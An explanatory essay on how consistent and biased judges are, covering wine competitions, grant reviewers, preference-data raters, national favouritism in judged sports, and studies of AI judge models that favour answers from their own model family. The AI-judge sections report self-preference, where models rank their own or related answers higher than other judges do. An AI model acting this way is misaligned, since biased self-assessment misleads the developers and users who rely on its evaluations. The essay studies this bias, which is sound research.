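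Medal groups are a rough measure of consistency. The International Organisation of Vine and Wine sets the cutoffs for bronze, silver and gold at 80, 85 and 90 points. A judge who scores three identical glasses 84, 85 and 86 therefore awards a bronze and two silvers, while one who scores them 85, 87 and 89 awards three silvers despite being less consistent. Judges also seem to have the cutoffs in mind. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) describes an analysis of 8,400 ratings under this system in which scores clustered just below the cutoffs.

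The three glasses may not have tasted identical, either, because each followed a different wine and the judges' palates tired as the flight went on. Some of the inconsistency may therefore have been an order effect. Even so, a State Fair judge's ratings of the same wine varied with a standard deviation of about 1.3 on a scale of ten ratings, significantly less than random draws would give.

Bodington cites a long list of studies, from 1955 onwards, that found such variation within a single judge, including Ashton's 2012 work on the reliability and consensus of experienced judges. One of the largest, the Australian study *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawel and Godden, 2008), tested 571 people, mostly winemakers, who attended an advanced tasting course at some point over 15 years. The tasters knew that someone was checking their consistency,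 but not which wines were duplicates. About two thirds were significantly reliable on red wines, and half on whites. The researchers suspect that a red wine's color gives a clue to its quality, which would make it easier to give the same score twice.

"Significantly reliable" means only that the two sets of scores were correlated more strongly than chance would explain, so this higher figure is not directly comparable with the State Fair's one in ten. In *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) applied a stricter standard to both groups. He used weighted kappa, which measures agreement, corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses. He proposed 0.7 as the minimum for an expert, and fewer than 30% of the judges in either study reached it. Most of the apparent gap between California and Australia therefore comes from the choice of test.

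### Testing judges and removing them

One remedy for unreliable judges is to test them and invite back only those who pass, but judges can pass by luck. Hodgson and Cao (2013) calculated how likely that is under several definitions of "similar" marks for the same wine in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*.

A judge who picks at random between no award, bronze, silver and gold gives three identical glasses the same award one time in 16. If the test also accepts neighboring awards, such as two silvers and a gold, the random judge passes 22 times in 64, or 34% of the time. Requiring an exact match on two sets of three glasses cuts the chance to one in 256, but it also fails many good judges who make one mistake.

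When Hodgson and Cao applied their test to a major competition, few judges passed. Many who failed had long careers in the wine industry, so experience was a poor guide to consistency. Hodgson and Cao then questioned whether experts can give consistent marks in such competitions at all.

Passing one year is also a poor guide to passing the next. Suppose all 67 judges at a competition had the same one-in-ten chance of passing each year. About seven would pass each year, and the organizers might take them for the best tasters, but on average fewer than one would pass two years running. To find out whether some judges are better, organizers have to test the same people repeatedly and see whether more of them keep passing than chance would predict. *Wine competitions are they a hoax* (2009), written by a judge at the State Fair, reports that InterVin, a Canadian competition, removed judges only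 after repeated failures, and that the State Fair introduced smaller flights to help with reliability.

The State Fair also tried an entrance exam for judges. In 2013, it was the only competition that required a credential from every judge, according to Lake Tahoe News' *South Lake Tahoe restaurateur judges state fair wine competition*. Candidates could take a class at the University of California, Davis, on common defects in wine, and then had to pass the university's sensory exam. Pucilowski writes that the competition later dropped the exam, and that judges were not very consistent. Such an exam can show that someone recognizes a spoiled wine, but most medals depend on a different skill, which is giving the same sound wine the same score twice.

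It also helps to know how a judge is going wrong, because an organizer can correct a constant bias by arithmetic, but no adjustment to the scores will help if the judge can't tell the wines apart. *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics* (Cao and Stokes, 2010) separated bias, discrimination and variation, which correspond roughly to severity, how strongly a judge's marks respond to quality, and noise. The paper also suggests using the results to train judges as well as to select them.

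Every duplicate glass takes up a place that an entrant's wine could have had, so Bodington (2021), in *Rate the Raters*, used ordinary competition results and rated each judge by how well their marks correlated with those of the others. The 54 judges rated 2,811 wines between them. Most showed a strong positive correlation, but the marks of about 10% were indistinguishable from random ones. Most correlations between pairs of judges in the same 2019 data lay between 0.3 and 0.7.

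Bodington's method measures consensus, so it can give a low rank to a perfectly reliable judge. A judge who always favors sharp, acidic whites that her colleagues find sour might give duplicate glasses the same mark every time. She would do very well on a test with hidden duplicates, but Bodington's method would put her near the bottom because her marks correlate poorly with the others'. OpenAI ran the same risk of rejecting consistent raters when it picked contractors partly by their agreement with its own researchers.

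### Grant reviewers and the range of applications

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, sends each grant application to a few scientists, who score it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). Records of real reviews are hard for outsiders to get, so Elizabeth Pier and colleagues simulated the process in detail for the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018). They had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications, and most reviewers scored about two each. The estimated correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same application was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14.

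Pier's team then compared the scores with the written critiques. Each reviewer was internally consistent, but reviewers did not agree on how to turn a number of weaknesses into a score. One might give a 2 for three weaknesses and another a 5. This is a difference in severity or scale use. Side-by-side comparison would remove differences in severity, and statisticians can estimate and subtract them when reviewers score enough applications. But the reviewers also disagreed in their written opinions of the applications, and converting the scores would not fix that disagreement.

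The simulation measured how much reviewers agreed with each other, but not whether a reviewer would have given the same application the same score a month later. The disagreement may therefore have been a mix of firm differences of opinion and noise.

NIH had already funded all 25 applications, which is the main reason to doubt that reviewers are as arbitrary as the zero suggests. In the formula for consensus, Q is the variance in quality among the items judged. Suppose Q is 0.52 across all applications and the other terms in the denominator add up to 1. Consensus is then 0.52/1.52, or 0.34. If we keep only the strongest applications, so that Q drops to 0.05, consensus drops to 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05, even though the reviewers and their standards are the same.

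Real scores from the full range of applications show much more agreement. The single-reviewer correlation was 0.34 in a random sample of 2,076 applications that NIH received for its 2014–2016 funding years, and 0.37 for 72 applications to a program reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Averaging three reviewers' scores raises these figures to 0.61 and 0.64, which a common rule of thumb classes as good. But the NIH estimate fell to exactly zero when statisticians kept less than the top 69% of applications. The applications in Pier's study came from roughly the top 18%.

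The usual estimate of consensus adds to the problem because it is exactly zero whenever the average scores for different applications vary no more than disagreement among reviewers alone would produce. With two or three reviewers per application, this can easily happen by chance, even when the applications do differ.

The objection is sound, but the figure of 69% probably exaggerates it. The calculation ranked applications by the same scores whose agreement it then measured. Keeping only applications whose average score fell within a narrow band lowers the estimate of agreement more than choosing strong applications independently would. NIH had chosen Pier's 25 applications based on earlier reviews by other people. Her result also covers the range that matters most to applicants, since a funder with little money has to choose among strong applications. Reviewers seem able to tell poor applications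 from good ones but seem to have great trouble ranking the good ones. Even across the full range, about two thirds of the variance in one reviewer's score comes from something other than quality that reviewers agree on.

Agreement among people who rate AI answers also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. The two answers in a comparison often come from the same model and are about equally good. If two raters have identical views and each follows the Bradley–Terry model, they agree on 61% of pairs whose scores differ by 1 and 79% of pairs whose scores differ by 2. Anthropic's 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers in 2022 could therefore come from close pairs as easily as from different tastes. To find out which, a developer needs the same raters to judge some of the same pairs again.

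### Raters who score similar prompts differently

Preference datasets rarely give a rater the same item twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for near-repeats in two datasets where this was possible: PRISM, where people scored chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, where 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, and counted two prompts as similar if their lists were close enough. They called a pair of similar items inconsistent if one rater's scores for them differed by 15 points or more, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a single rater's scores.

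By this measure, 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Since the overall PRISM rate was only 20%, the raters at or above the median can have supplied at most about 35% of the pairs, so many of these individual rates must be based on very few pairs.

One rater scored the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In it, a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. Another rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to the same request in more technical wording. Ghafouri and colleagues call the scores for "Hello" a non-attitude, meaning that the rater had no opinion but had to enter a number. In the reactor case, they think the rater formed a judgment on the spot and was swayed by the wording.

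Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where a rater scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 of them as non-attitudes. Another 14 looked like judgments formed on the spot. In one, a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can seem balanced at one time and evasive at another. The average difference in the 44 cases was 35 points, but that isn't the typical difference between repeated scores, because the researchers selected only cases with large differences.

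The PluriHarms figure is harder to interpret because it rests on only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that only three of those pairs meant the same thing. In the other four, they judged one prompt to be more harmful, so a rater who noticed the difference and scored the worse prompt 20 points higher would count as inconsistent under the 15-point rule. On the three equivalent pairs, which are a cleaner test, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

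These numbers also can't be compared directly with Hodgson's. His judges tasted the same wine more than once, whereas most of these raters read two different prompts. The researchers also acknowledge that a rater who chooses between two answers may be more consistent than one who gives a score out of 100.

### Whom a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what would happen if a developer dropped the least consistent raters. In PluriHarms, dropping them flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. Across raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

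The abstract describes 13 points as the shift caused by filtering, but the main text gives it as the difference between the two halves. If both halves supplied the same number of scores, dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by half that difference, about 6.6 points, which is still substantial.

If inconsistent raters held the same opinions as the others and differed only by random error, removing them would make the average more precise without moving it in any particular direction. The average did move, so the filter removed something besides noise. At least three explanations are possible, and they call for different responses.

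- The inconsistent raters may be more tolerant. Someone who thinks that many of these requests are harmless in some settings and dangerous in others might well score similar prompts differently. Dropping such people would remove a point of view.
- They may have been careless. A person who clicks at random averages about 50, which pulls the average down if most of the prompts deserve more than that. Filtering would then be a correction. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this is the whole story, because raters who passed attention checks were also inconsistent.
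- The scale may make severe raters look consistent. Suppose a rater's scores wobble with a standard deviation of 15 points. Around the middle of the scale, two scores for the same prompt will differ by at least 15 points 48% of the time. If the rater's true opinion is 100, where the scale stops, they will do so only 22% of the time.

The third explanation is the same effect that may have made wine judges look steadier about bad wines. It would also make raters who score everything near zero look steadier, so it can produce a correlation like −0.65 only if there are few such raters, which is plausible in a dataset about harmful requests. It probably accounts for some of the correlation, but the published figures are not enough to tell how much.

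Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral measures explained little or none of why some raters were inconsistent. This eases the worry that a filter for inconsistency would mostly remove, say, older people or conservatives. But the filter could still remove people with a particular opinion about harm. The dropped raters were on average more permissive, whatever their age or politics, so dropping them makes the labels stricter.

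The 18.6% also needs a baseline, because removing raters at random flips close votes too. If 11 raters split six to five on whether a prompt is harmful, and a developer keeps five of them at random, the majority flips 39% of the time. Consistency can explain only the part of the 18.6% that exceeds the flip rate from removing the same number of raters at random. A better test would compare consistent and inconsistent raters who have the same average harm score. If the labels still changed more than under random removal, severity could not be the reason.

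Filtering out raters can increase the pool's tilt even when the filter works as intended. In the earlier example of 40 raters with equal shares, the typical tilt towards a feature such as length was 0.079. If the developer drops half of them, it rises to 0.112, though individual choices become less noisy. This trade-off makes more sense when each prompt has only a few scores, as in harm labelling, than when a reward model learns from a hundred thousand comparisons.

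Switching from scores to comparisons would remove the effect of plain severity but might not remove the effect of permissiveness. If raters compare a useful but slightly risky answer with a refusal, a permissive rater will pick the useful answer more often, and the reward model will learn from that choice. Filtering out permissive raters would then shift the reward model towards refusals without anyone having decided on it, and the change would look like an improvement in data quality. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

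A consistency filter also misses differences in how raters interpret the question. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who takes it to mean "comforting" can each give the same verdict whenever an answer is repeated. Both would pass a test with repeated items, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, and the reward model would average their judgments on two different questions. To detect the difference, a developer would have to compare how different groups of raters respond to the same items, or ask raters what they thought the word meant.

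## Records of who marked whom: nationality in judged sports

A judge who favours athletes from her own country can still give the same performance the same mark every time, so hidden repeats wouldn't expose her bias. To detect it, researchers need marks from several judges for each performance, and each judge's country. Many international sports publish such records, and researchers have used them to measure national bias since at least the 1980s.

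### Separating favouritism from quality and severity

Suppose three judges mark three skaters out of 100.

| Skater | French judge | Canadian judge | Italian judge | French judge minus average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 71 | 70 | 72 | 0 |
| Japanese | 78 | 80 | 82 | −3 |
| Korean | 73 | 75 | 77 | −3 |

The French judge marks two of the three skaters three points below her colleagues' average, but her mark for the third, who is French, matches their average. She is therefore more lenient with her compatriot than with the other two, even though his mark is the lowest of the three she gives.

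Subtracting within a row removes the quality of the performance, since all three judges watched the same one. Her severity is the same in every row, so comparing the rows of the last column removes it too. The remaining 0 − (−3) = 3 points are her compatriot premium.

A regression makes this comparison for thousands of marks at once:

mark = performance term + judge term + β·(compatriot) + noise

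Here "compatriot" is 1 if the judge and the athlete are from the same country and 0 otherwise, and β is the average premium. This is the earlier equation for a rater's liking, with nationality as the feature and a single average affinity for all judges.

The performance term absorbs anything that affected the whole panel's marks, including a noisy home crowd or a skater's fame. This makes it hard to mistake quality for favouritism, but the regression also can't detect favouritism that all the judges share. A positive β also doesn't explain why a judge gives a compatriot higher marks. She may want her compatriot to win, share a taste in choreography with skaters from her country, or know the skater's ability from domestic competitions.

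### Which sports show a premium

Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found that judges in Olympic winter sports gave their own countries' athletes higher marks than other judges did. In ski jumping, the rest of the panel compensated for this favouritism, while in figure skating judges seemed to trade votes and mark in blocs.

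The way each sport chose its judges may have contributed. National federations picked the skating judges, and biased judges were more likely to be sent to the Olympics. In ski jumping, where a central body picked the judges, biased judges were less likely to be sent.

Emerson, Seltzer and Lin (2009) applied a regression to diving at the 2000 Sydney Olympics. In *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, Heiniger and Mercier (2018) cite this as one of several studies showing national bias, then analyze about 106,000 marks from 21 gymnastics competitions.

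Gymnastics judges agree more closely about excellent routines than about mediocre ones. In men's artistic gymnastics, a judge's typical error is 0.31 points for a routine worth 7.0 and 0.09 for one worth 9.5. Heiniger and Mercier therefore measured the premium as a share of the typical error at each level. A premium of 0.1 points hardly matters to a gymnast who deserves 7.0, but it can decide a medal at 9.5.

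Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, use a similar unit, the usual spread of the judges' marks for one performance. They studied freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a large channel of snow, and cite earlier estimates for dressage and figure skating. The two units aren't identical, so only the large differences in this table mean much.

| Sport | Compatriot premium, as a share of the usual spread |
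|---|---|
| Figure skating | 0.47 |
| Men's artistic gymnastics | 0.43 |
| Rhythmic gymnastics | 0.34 |
| Women's artistic gymnastics | 0.28 |
| Aerobic gymnastics | 0.25 |
| Dressage | 0.24 |
| Freeski halfpipe, before 2018/19 | 0.16 (men), 0.17 (women) |
| Acrobatic gymnastics | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Trampoline | −0.05 (not significant) |

For the last two results, the 95% confidence intervals (about −0.08 to 0.16 for acrobatics and −0.15 to 0.05 for trampoline) rule out a premium as large as the one in men's artistic gymnastics, so small samples alone don't explain the difference. The reason is unclear. Trampoline uses the median mark for each jump, which leaves a single judge little to gain, but acrobatics doesn't use the median.

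Among the top eight in finals, the premium in men's artistic gymnastics rose to 0.68, or between 0.06 and 0.15 points. Heiniger and Mercier also recalculated the all-around finals in which a judge shared a gymnast's nationality, leaving out that judge's marks for that gymnast. The ranking changed in 42% of these finals, and the podium changed in one. Leaving out a neutral judge's marks would also reorder some close finals, so favouritism accounts for only part of the 42%.

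### Ten seasons of figure skating

*Taste or Strategy?* (Liu and Shen, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It covers 172 competitions from the 2016/17 season, when skating stopped keeping its judges anonymous, to 2025/26. The data contain 206,983 judge-performance pairs, from 620 judges and 23,254 performances.

Skating judges grade every jump, spin and step sequence, and also mark qualities such as composition. To get one number per judge, Liu and Shen calculated the total a performance would have received if the whole panel had given that judge's marks. They expressed this total as a percentage of the highest score in the same season and event, ignoring the top scorer so that one exceptional skater wouldn't set the scale.

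On this scale, judges marked their compatriots 1.73% higher than the rest of the panel did, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 1.8%. The gap was about twice as large in ice dance as in men's and women's singles. Within singles programs, it was larger for step and choreographic sequences than for jumps and spins. It seems to be largest where a mark depends most on personal interpretation, as Zitzewitz also found. The average gap fell over the ten seasons.

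The premium varied widely among judges with enough marks to measure it. The median was 1.65%, with a tenth of judges below 0.13% and a tenth above 3.30%. Some of this spread is estimation noise. After correcting for the number of tests, Liu and Shen found 60 judges with a significantly positive premium and none with a significantly negative one. They warn against treating such a list as a ranking of the worst offenders, because the test is more likely to pick out judges who sat on many panels.

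Liu and Shen also looked for the vote trading that Zitzewitz had described. The basic regression can't detect it, because if a French judge's presence leads the whole panel to mark French skaters up, the performance term absorbs the increase. Researchers instead have to compare a skater's marks from panels with and without a compatriot judge, but those marks may differ because she skated better at one competition than at the other.

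Other judges gave skaters from a fellow judge's country 0.27% more in this comparison. When Liu and Shen controlled for factors such as the skater's past results and choreographer, the gap fell to 0.14% and was no longer statistically significant, though an effect on the component marks remained. The original gap may have arisen because federations with improving skaters send more judges. The results weaken the case for vote trading in recent seasons, but they don't overturn a finding about skating before 2006, when the sport had different rules and judges.

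### Strategy or shared taste

A judge who wants her compatriot to win can also mark down the compatriot's rivals. Liu and Shen counted two skaters as close rivals if they started within three places of each other. Judges marked their compatriots' close rivals 0.12% lower than their colleagues did. The gap was 0.20% in the second part of a competition, where the leaders skate last, so skaters who start near each other are actual rivals.

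The penalty from each judge from a rival's country is about an eighth of the compatriot premium, but a skater has at most one compatriot on the panel and often faces several judges from rivals' countries. Three or four such penalties add up to 36–48% of the premium.

The penalty also depended on whether it could still help the judge's compatriot. In the second part of a competition, judges marked a rival who skated after their compatriot down by 0.26% if the compatriot was still in contention. If the compatriot was out of contention, the penalty was zero within the margin of error. A distaste for other countries' skating styles would not explain this difference, because it would not disappear when a compatriot fell out of contention.

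Heiniger and Mercier found no significant penalty on rivals in gymnastics, defining rivals as gymnasts who finished immediately above or below the judge's compatriot. But a judge who marks a rival down may change who finishes in those places, so this definition can distort the estimate. Liu and Shen's definition avoids this problem, but it includes some skaters who aren't real rivals, which makes their estimate too small. Gymnastics and skating may therefore differ less than the results suggest.

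Liu and Shen tested whether the premium itself is strategic by using competitions, mostly junior events, where organizers draw the start order of the first program by lot. A judge whose compatriot skates first doesn't yet know how well the others will do, or how large a favour would have to be to affect the result. A judge whose compatriot skates last can see whether a favour would change the result, and skip it if not. If the premium came from shared taste or familiarity instead, it should not depend on the start order.

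The estimated premium fell from 1.99% for the first skater to 1.29% for the last, with an average of 1.64%. If taste and familiarity have the same effect at every position, they can explain at most 1.29%. The remaining 0.35%, about a fifth of the average premium, needs another explanation. Allowing for sampling error, that share could be from about a tenth to a third.

Liu and Shen's result is a lower bound on the share of the premium that comes from strategy. The other four fifths could be taste, familiarity or more strategy. The bound depends on familiarity having the same effect throughout a competition. But a judge might rely more on what she already knows about her compatriot early on, when she has seen few other skaters. The premium would then decline along the start order even without strategy.

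The rival penalty is better evidence of strategy because it depends on whether the compatriot can still win. Judges also seem to have responded to the rest of the panel. In the second part of competitions between 2018 and 2022, the premium was 0.42% higher when all the close rivals still to skate had compatriots on the panel than when none did. The corresponding test for later seasons found no such response.

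### What dropping the extreme marks removes

Panels usually discard the highest and lowest marks and average the rest. This trimmed mean leaves most of a biased judge's influence in place, as the following example shows.

Suppose nine judges would honestly give a performance the marks 71 through 79, one each. The panel drops the lowest and highest marks and averages the other seven, which gives 75. If the judge who would have given 75 adds two points for a compatriot, her 77 is still below the top mark, so it counts, and the score rises by 2/7, or 0.29 points. In a plain average of all nine marks, it would have risen by only 2/9, or 0.22.

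If she adds ten points instead, the panel drops her 85 but keeps the 79 it would otherwise have dropped, so the score still rises by 0.57 points. A plain average would have risen by 1.11. Trimming removes about half of the ten-point favour but amplifies the modest one.

Liu and Shen worked out the general case, in which the judges' honest marks vary independently around the true quality and follow a normal distribution. If one judge adds slightly more bias, the expected trimmed mean rises by this multiple of the rise in a plain average:

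(9/7)·[1 − P(her mark is the highest) − P(her mark is the lowest)]

An unbiased judge has a one-in-nine chance of giving the highest mark and the same chance of giving the lowest, so the multiple starts at (9/7)·(7/9) = 1, and trimming removes almost none of a small bias. As the bias grows, her mark is the highest more often and the multiple falls. For a judge with the median premium, about 97% of the effect on a plain average remains after trimming, and even at the 95th percentile 87.5% remains.

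Researchers disagree about whether panels should drop more of the extreme marks. Heiniger and Mercier recommend doing so in gymnastics finals where compatriot judges are unavoidable. Zitzewitz concluded that ski jumping and skating already dropped too many, since dropping marks discards information and may make vote trading easier.

Trimming could still help by changing how judges behave, for instance if they are embarrassed to have their marks crossed out. Freeski halfpipe used panels of five without trimming until the 2018/19 season, then usually panels of six with trimming. Krumer and colleagues compared 29,383 scores from before and after the change. The compatriot premium in judges' own scores, before any trimming, fell from 0.365 points out of 100 to 0.125.

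The drop is not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.57 points to a rise of about 0.09. It was large and significant in men's finals, but women's finals showed almost no change. An alert for large gaps between judges' scores came in soon after trimming and may have made judges more careful. Figure skating judges give the 1.73% premium even though their panels trim scores, so at best trimming deters favouritism in some sports.

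### Redrawing the 2026 Olympic ice dance panels

In ice dance at the Milan Olympics, the French couple beat the American couple by 0.46 points in the rhythm dance and 0.97 in the free dance. The French judge's free dance marks put the Americans 7.71 points behind, while five of the other eight judges had them ahead. Officials responded that some range of scores within a panel is normal.

Liu and Shen asked how much the outcome depended on which judges the organizers drew. Thirteen judges were available, nine sat for each dance, and the rules allowed 90,090 combinations of panels. In the simulation, judges who had actually sat kept their marks, apart from a small adjustment for their new colleagues. For the others, Liu and Shen took the average marks of judges whose countries weren't on the podium and added the premium estimated for the judge's country and the estimated effects of rivals and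 colleagues.

A different couple won the title in 45–57% of the redraws. To estimate how often this would happen without bias, Liu and Shen treated the official scores as the couples' true quality and let the judges disagree only at random. The winner then changed in 32–34% of the redraws.

The 57% is not comparable with these figures, because it comes from a simulation with no random disagreement. Without either bias or disagreement, the title would never change. The simulations that included both gave about 45%, so bias raised the chance of a different winner by roughly 12 percentage points. This comparison is also rough, because the two simulations start from different estimates of how good the couples were.

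The rhythm dance shows how much one judge can matter. With random disagreement included, the French couple led on 65% of panels that, like the real one, had the French judge but not the American. They led on 42% of panels with both, 24% with neither, and 12% with only the American.

Liu and Shen say they don't mean to question the official result. They recommend keeping the leading skaters' countries off the panel or, if that isn't feasible, seating all of their judges or none. In the men's and pairs events, where the champions won by more than ten points, no redraw changed the winner.

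### Running the same test on preference data

Much of the preference data used to train reward models has only one label for each pair of answers and no record of who gave it, so the compatriot regression can't be run on it. To run it, a developer would need to record the raters' identities, have several raters judge the same pairs, and know something that links raters to answers, such as whether a rater wrote the prompt.

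The lesson about trimming does apply, because taking the majority of three labels for a pair is the same as taking the median. Suppose two raters are equally likely to pick either of two equally good answers, and the third picks the longer one 60% of the time. The first two disagree half the time, and the third then decides, so the longer answer wins 55% of majority votes. If the developer instead kept one of the three labels at random, it would win 53.3% of the time. Majority voting removes a lot of noise, but on close pairs it gives a slight bias more influence.

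### AI judges and their own model families

A crossed design is easy with AI judges, because a researcher can have every model judge every answer. The equivalent of a compatriot's performance is an answer from a model in the judge's own family, meaning one from the same developer or series, such as GPT or Qwen.

As in sport, researchers have to separate favouritism from quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge model may score its own answers higher than other models' simply because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how badly this can mislead. They collected 9,312 judgments from four families of openly available models, using 194 prompts and presenting every pair in both orders. No model judged its own answers, only those of another model in the same family.

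When the researchers compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased, with a gap of 16 percentage points. The judge from the Yi family looked neutral. But these gaps almost perfectly tracked how good each family's answers were. Comparing different judges' support for the same family gives another picture:

| Family of the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference, in percentage points |
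|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Support is the share of comparisons that the family's answers won, with ties counting half. The researchers calculated the differences before rounding. The Yi judge had seemed neutral only because Yi's answers were the weakest. Like the French judge in the first table, it rated its own side higher than the other judges did.

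The average difference of 6.7 points slightly overstates each judge's bias. When a Qwen answer is compared with a Yi answer, "the other judges" include the Yi judge, whose favouritism lowers their average support for Qwen. If all four judges favoured their own families equally, each would be about 5 points from neutral. Researchers can measure a skating judge's premium and rival penalty separately because the judge can raise one mark without changing the rest, whereas a judge choosing between two answers always penalizes one by favouring the other.

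However, a judge whose verdict changed with the order of the answers counted as undecided. This happened on 55% of pairs and pulled the estimates towards zero.

As a further check on quality, two people compared some of the same answers without knowing which models had written them. Adding their verdicts to the regression hardly changed the family effect, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. The two agreed on only about two thirds of the pairs, so this check could miss small differences in quality.

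*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models from four families. Each model answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. Models also ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than models from other families did, but this average includes each model's own answer, so it can't show how much a model favours the other one in its family.

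The effect ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the others, but the other judges also tended to rank that answer first, and the like-for-like difference was 0.97 places. Removing the list of grading criteria left the overall effect almost unchanged. The effect was about half as large in longer simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient.

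*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used a regression closer to the one for sport. It predicts an AI judge's score from human scores for the same answer, the judge's severity, and whether the answer came from the judge itself or another model in its family. The paper applied this regression to 5,364 answers from nine older models, with three people scoring each answer. GPT and Claude judges favoured answers from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

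The estimated favouritism for a judge's own answers was around 0.02 in a setting where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. That is small, but about as large as the gap between leading models. Because human scores are noisy, adjusting for them removes only part of the effect of quality, and the rest can look like favouritism when a family's answers are good. However, the main results held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with those of AI judges from other families.

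Other comparisons found smaller or mixed effects. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared judges on the same feedback. It reports that a Gemma judge favoured its own model family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports no consistent family advantage for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges. Its published scores can be subtracted in the same way as those in the skating table. On task accuracy, the GPT judge scored the GPT-based system 0.06 higher than the Gemini judge did and the Gemini-based system 0.05 lower, a relative advantage of 0.11 for the judges' own families. The same calculation gives −0.03 for description quality. With only two judges and two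 measures, this is weak evidence either way.

### Why an AI judge might favour its relatives

An AI judge may prefer text that resembles what it would have written. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. Per token (a word or piece of a word), a judge gave answers from its own model family about twice the probability that it gave to other families' answers. Including predictability in the regression reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the favouritism, because something else might make an answer both more predictable and better in the judge's view.

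If LLM judges prefer their own work because they recognize its style, the preference should disappear when there is no style to recognize. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models chose sets of constraints for a story from a shared pool, so the selections carried no writing style. When the judges didn't know who had made each selection, their preference for their own disappeared, and it reversed slightly after adjustment for quality and severity. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score whether or not the label was true.

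Ansari and colleagues found almost the opposite effect of revealing authorship. Showing the models' names reduced self-preference slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Their judges saw specific models' names instead of labels such as "self", which may explain the difference. Because the preference also appeared with the names hidden, Ansari and colleagues think judges are probably responding to features such as style, formatting or ways of reasoning. That would be closer to a skating judge's shared taste than to strategic marking. But hiding the names doesn't rule out loyalty, because a judge may still recognize its own answer. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models can recognize their own writing.

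The choice of AI judges can also change who wins. Awuni and colleagues report that giving one judge a family tie to one of the competing models changed 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel balanced across families. But changing a panel also changes some outcomes because judges ordinarily disagree, as in the ice dance simulation. Without an estimate of that effect, the whole 18.5% can't be attributed to favouritism.

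If a developer uses an AI judge to label preference data and only one of the two answers comes from the judge's model family, the reward model can learn that family's style as a mark of quality. If both answers come from the same model, any fixed bonus the judge gives that model's family cancels out, just as a rater's severity does. A preference for predictable text would not cancel out, because one answer will usually be more predictable to the judge than the other.

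## Experiments on the order in which items are judged

Nobody can assign judges' nationalities at random, but many contests draw lots for the running order. The draw doesn't depend on talent, so over many contests the people who go first should be as good, on average, as those who go last. If those who go last still get higher marks, their place in the order must have helped them. Researchers call this a natural experiment because chance sorts people into groups, as in a drug trial, without anyone planning a study. Liu and Shen used such draws to show that the compatriot premium in skating shrinks as the start order goes on.

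### A lottery for pianists and violinists

In the finals of the Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels, twelve musicians play in an order drawn by lot, two each evening. *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, an early study of the draw, found that a musician's final rank depended on the day of the performance, especially in piano contests. In *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions*, Glejser and Heyndels (2001) analyzed the piano and violin contests from 1956 to 1999 and found that musicians ranked higher if they played later in the week or second in the evening.

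The same two economists report the average ranks in *Naar wie moeten we dan luisteren?*, an article in the Dutch magazine ESB. If order made no difference, the expected average for every slot would be 6.5. Musicians who opened the final averaged 8.75, those who followed them that evening averaged 6.23, and those in the tenth slot did best, averaging 4.73. The period had about 22 finals, so each average has a standard error of roughly 0.7 places. The opener's disadvantage is about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The tenth slot's advantage is less certain, because the best of twelve slots would average about 5.3 by chance alone.

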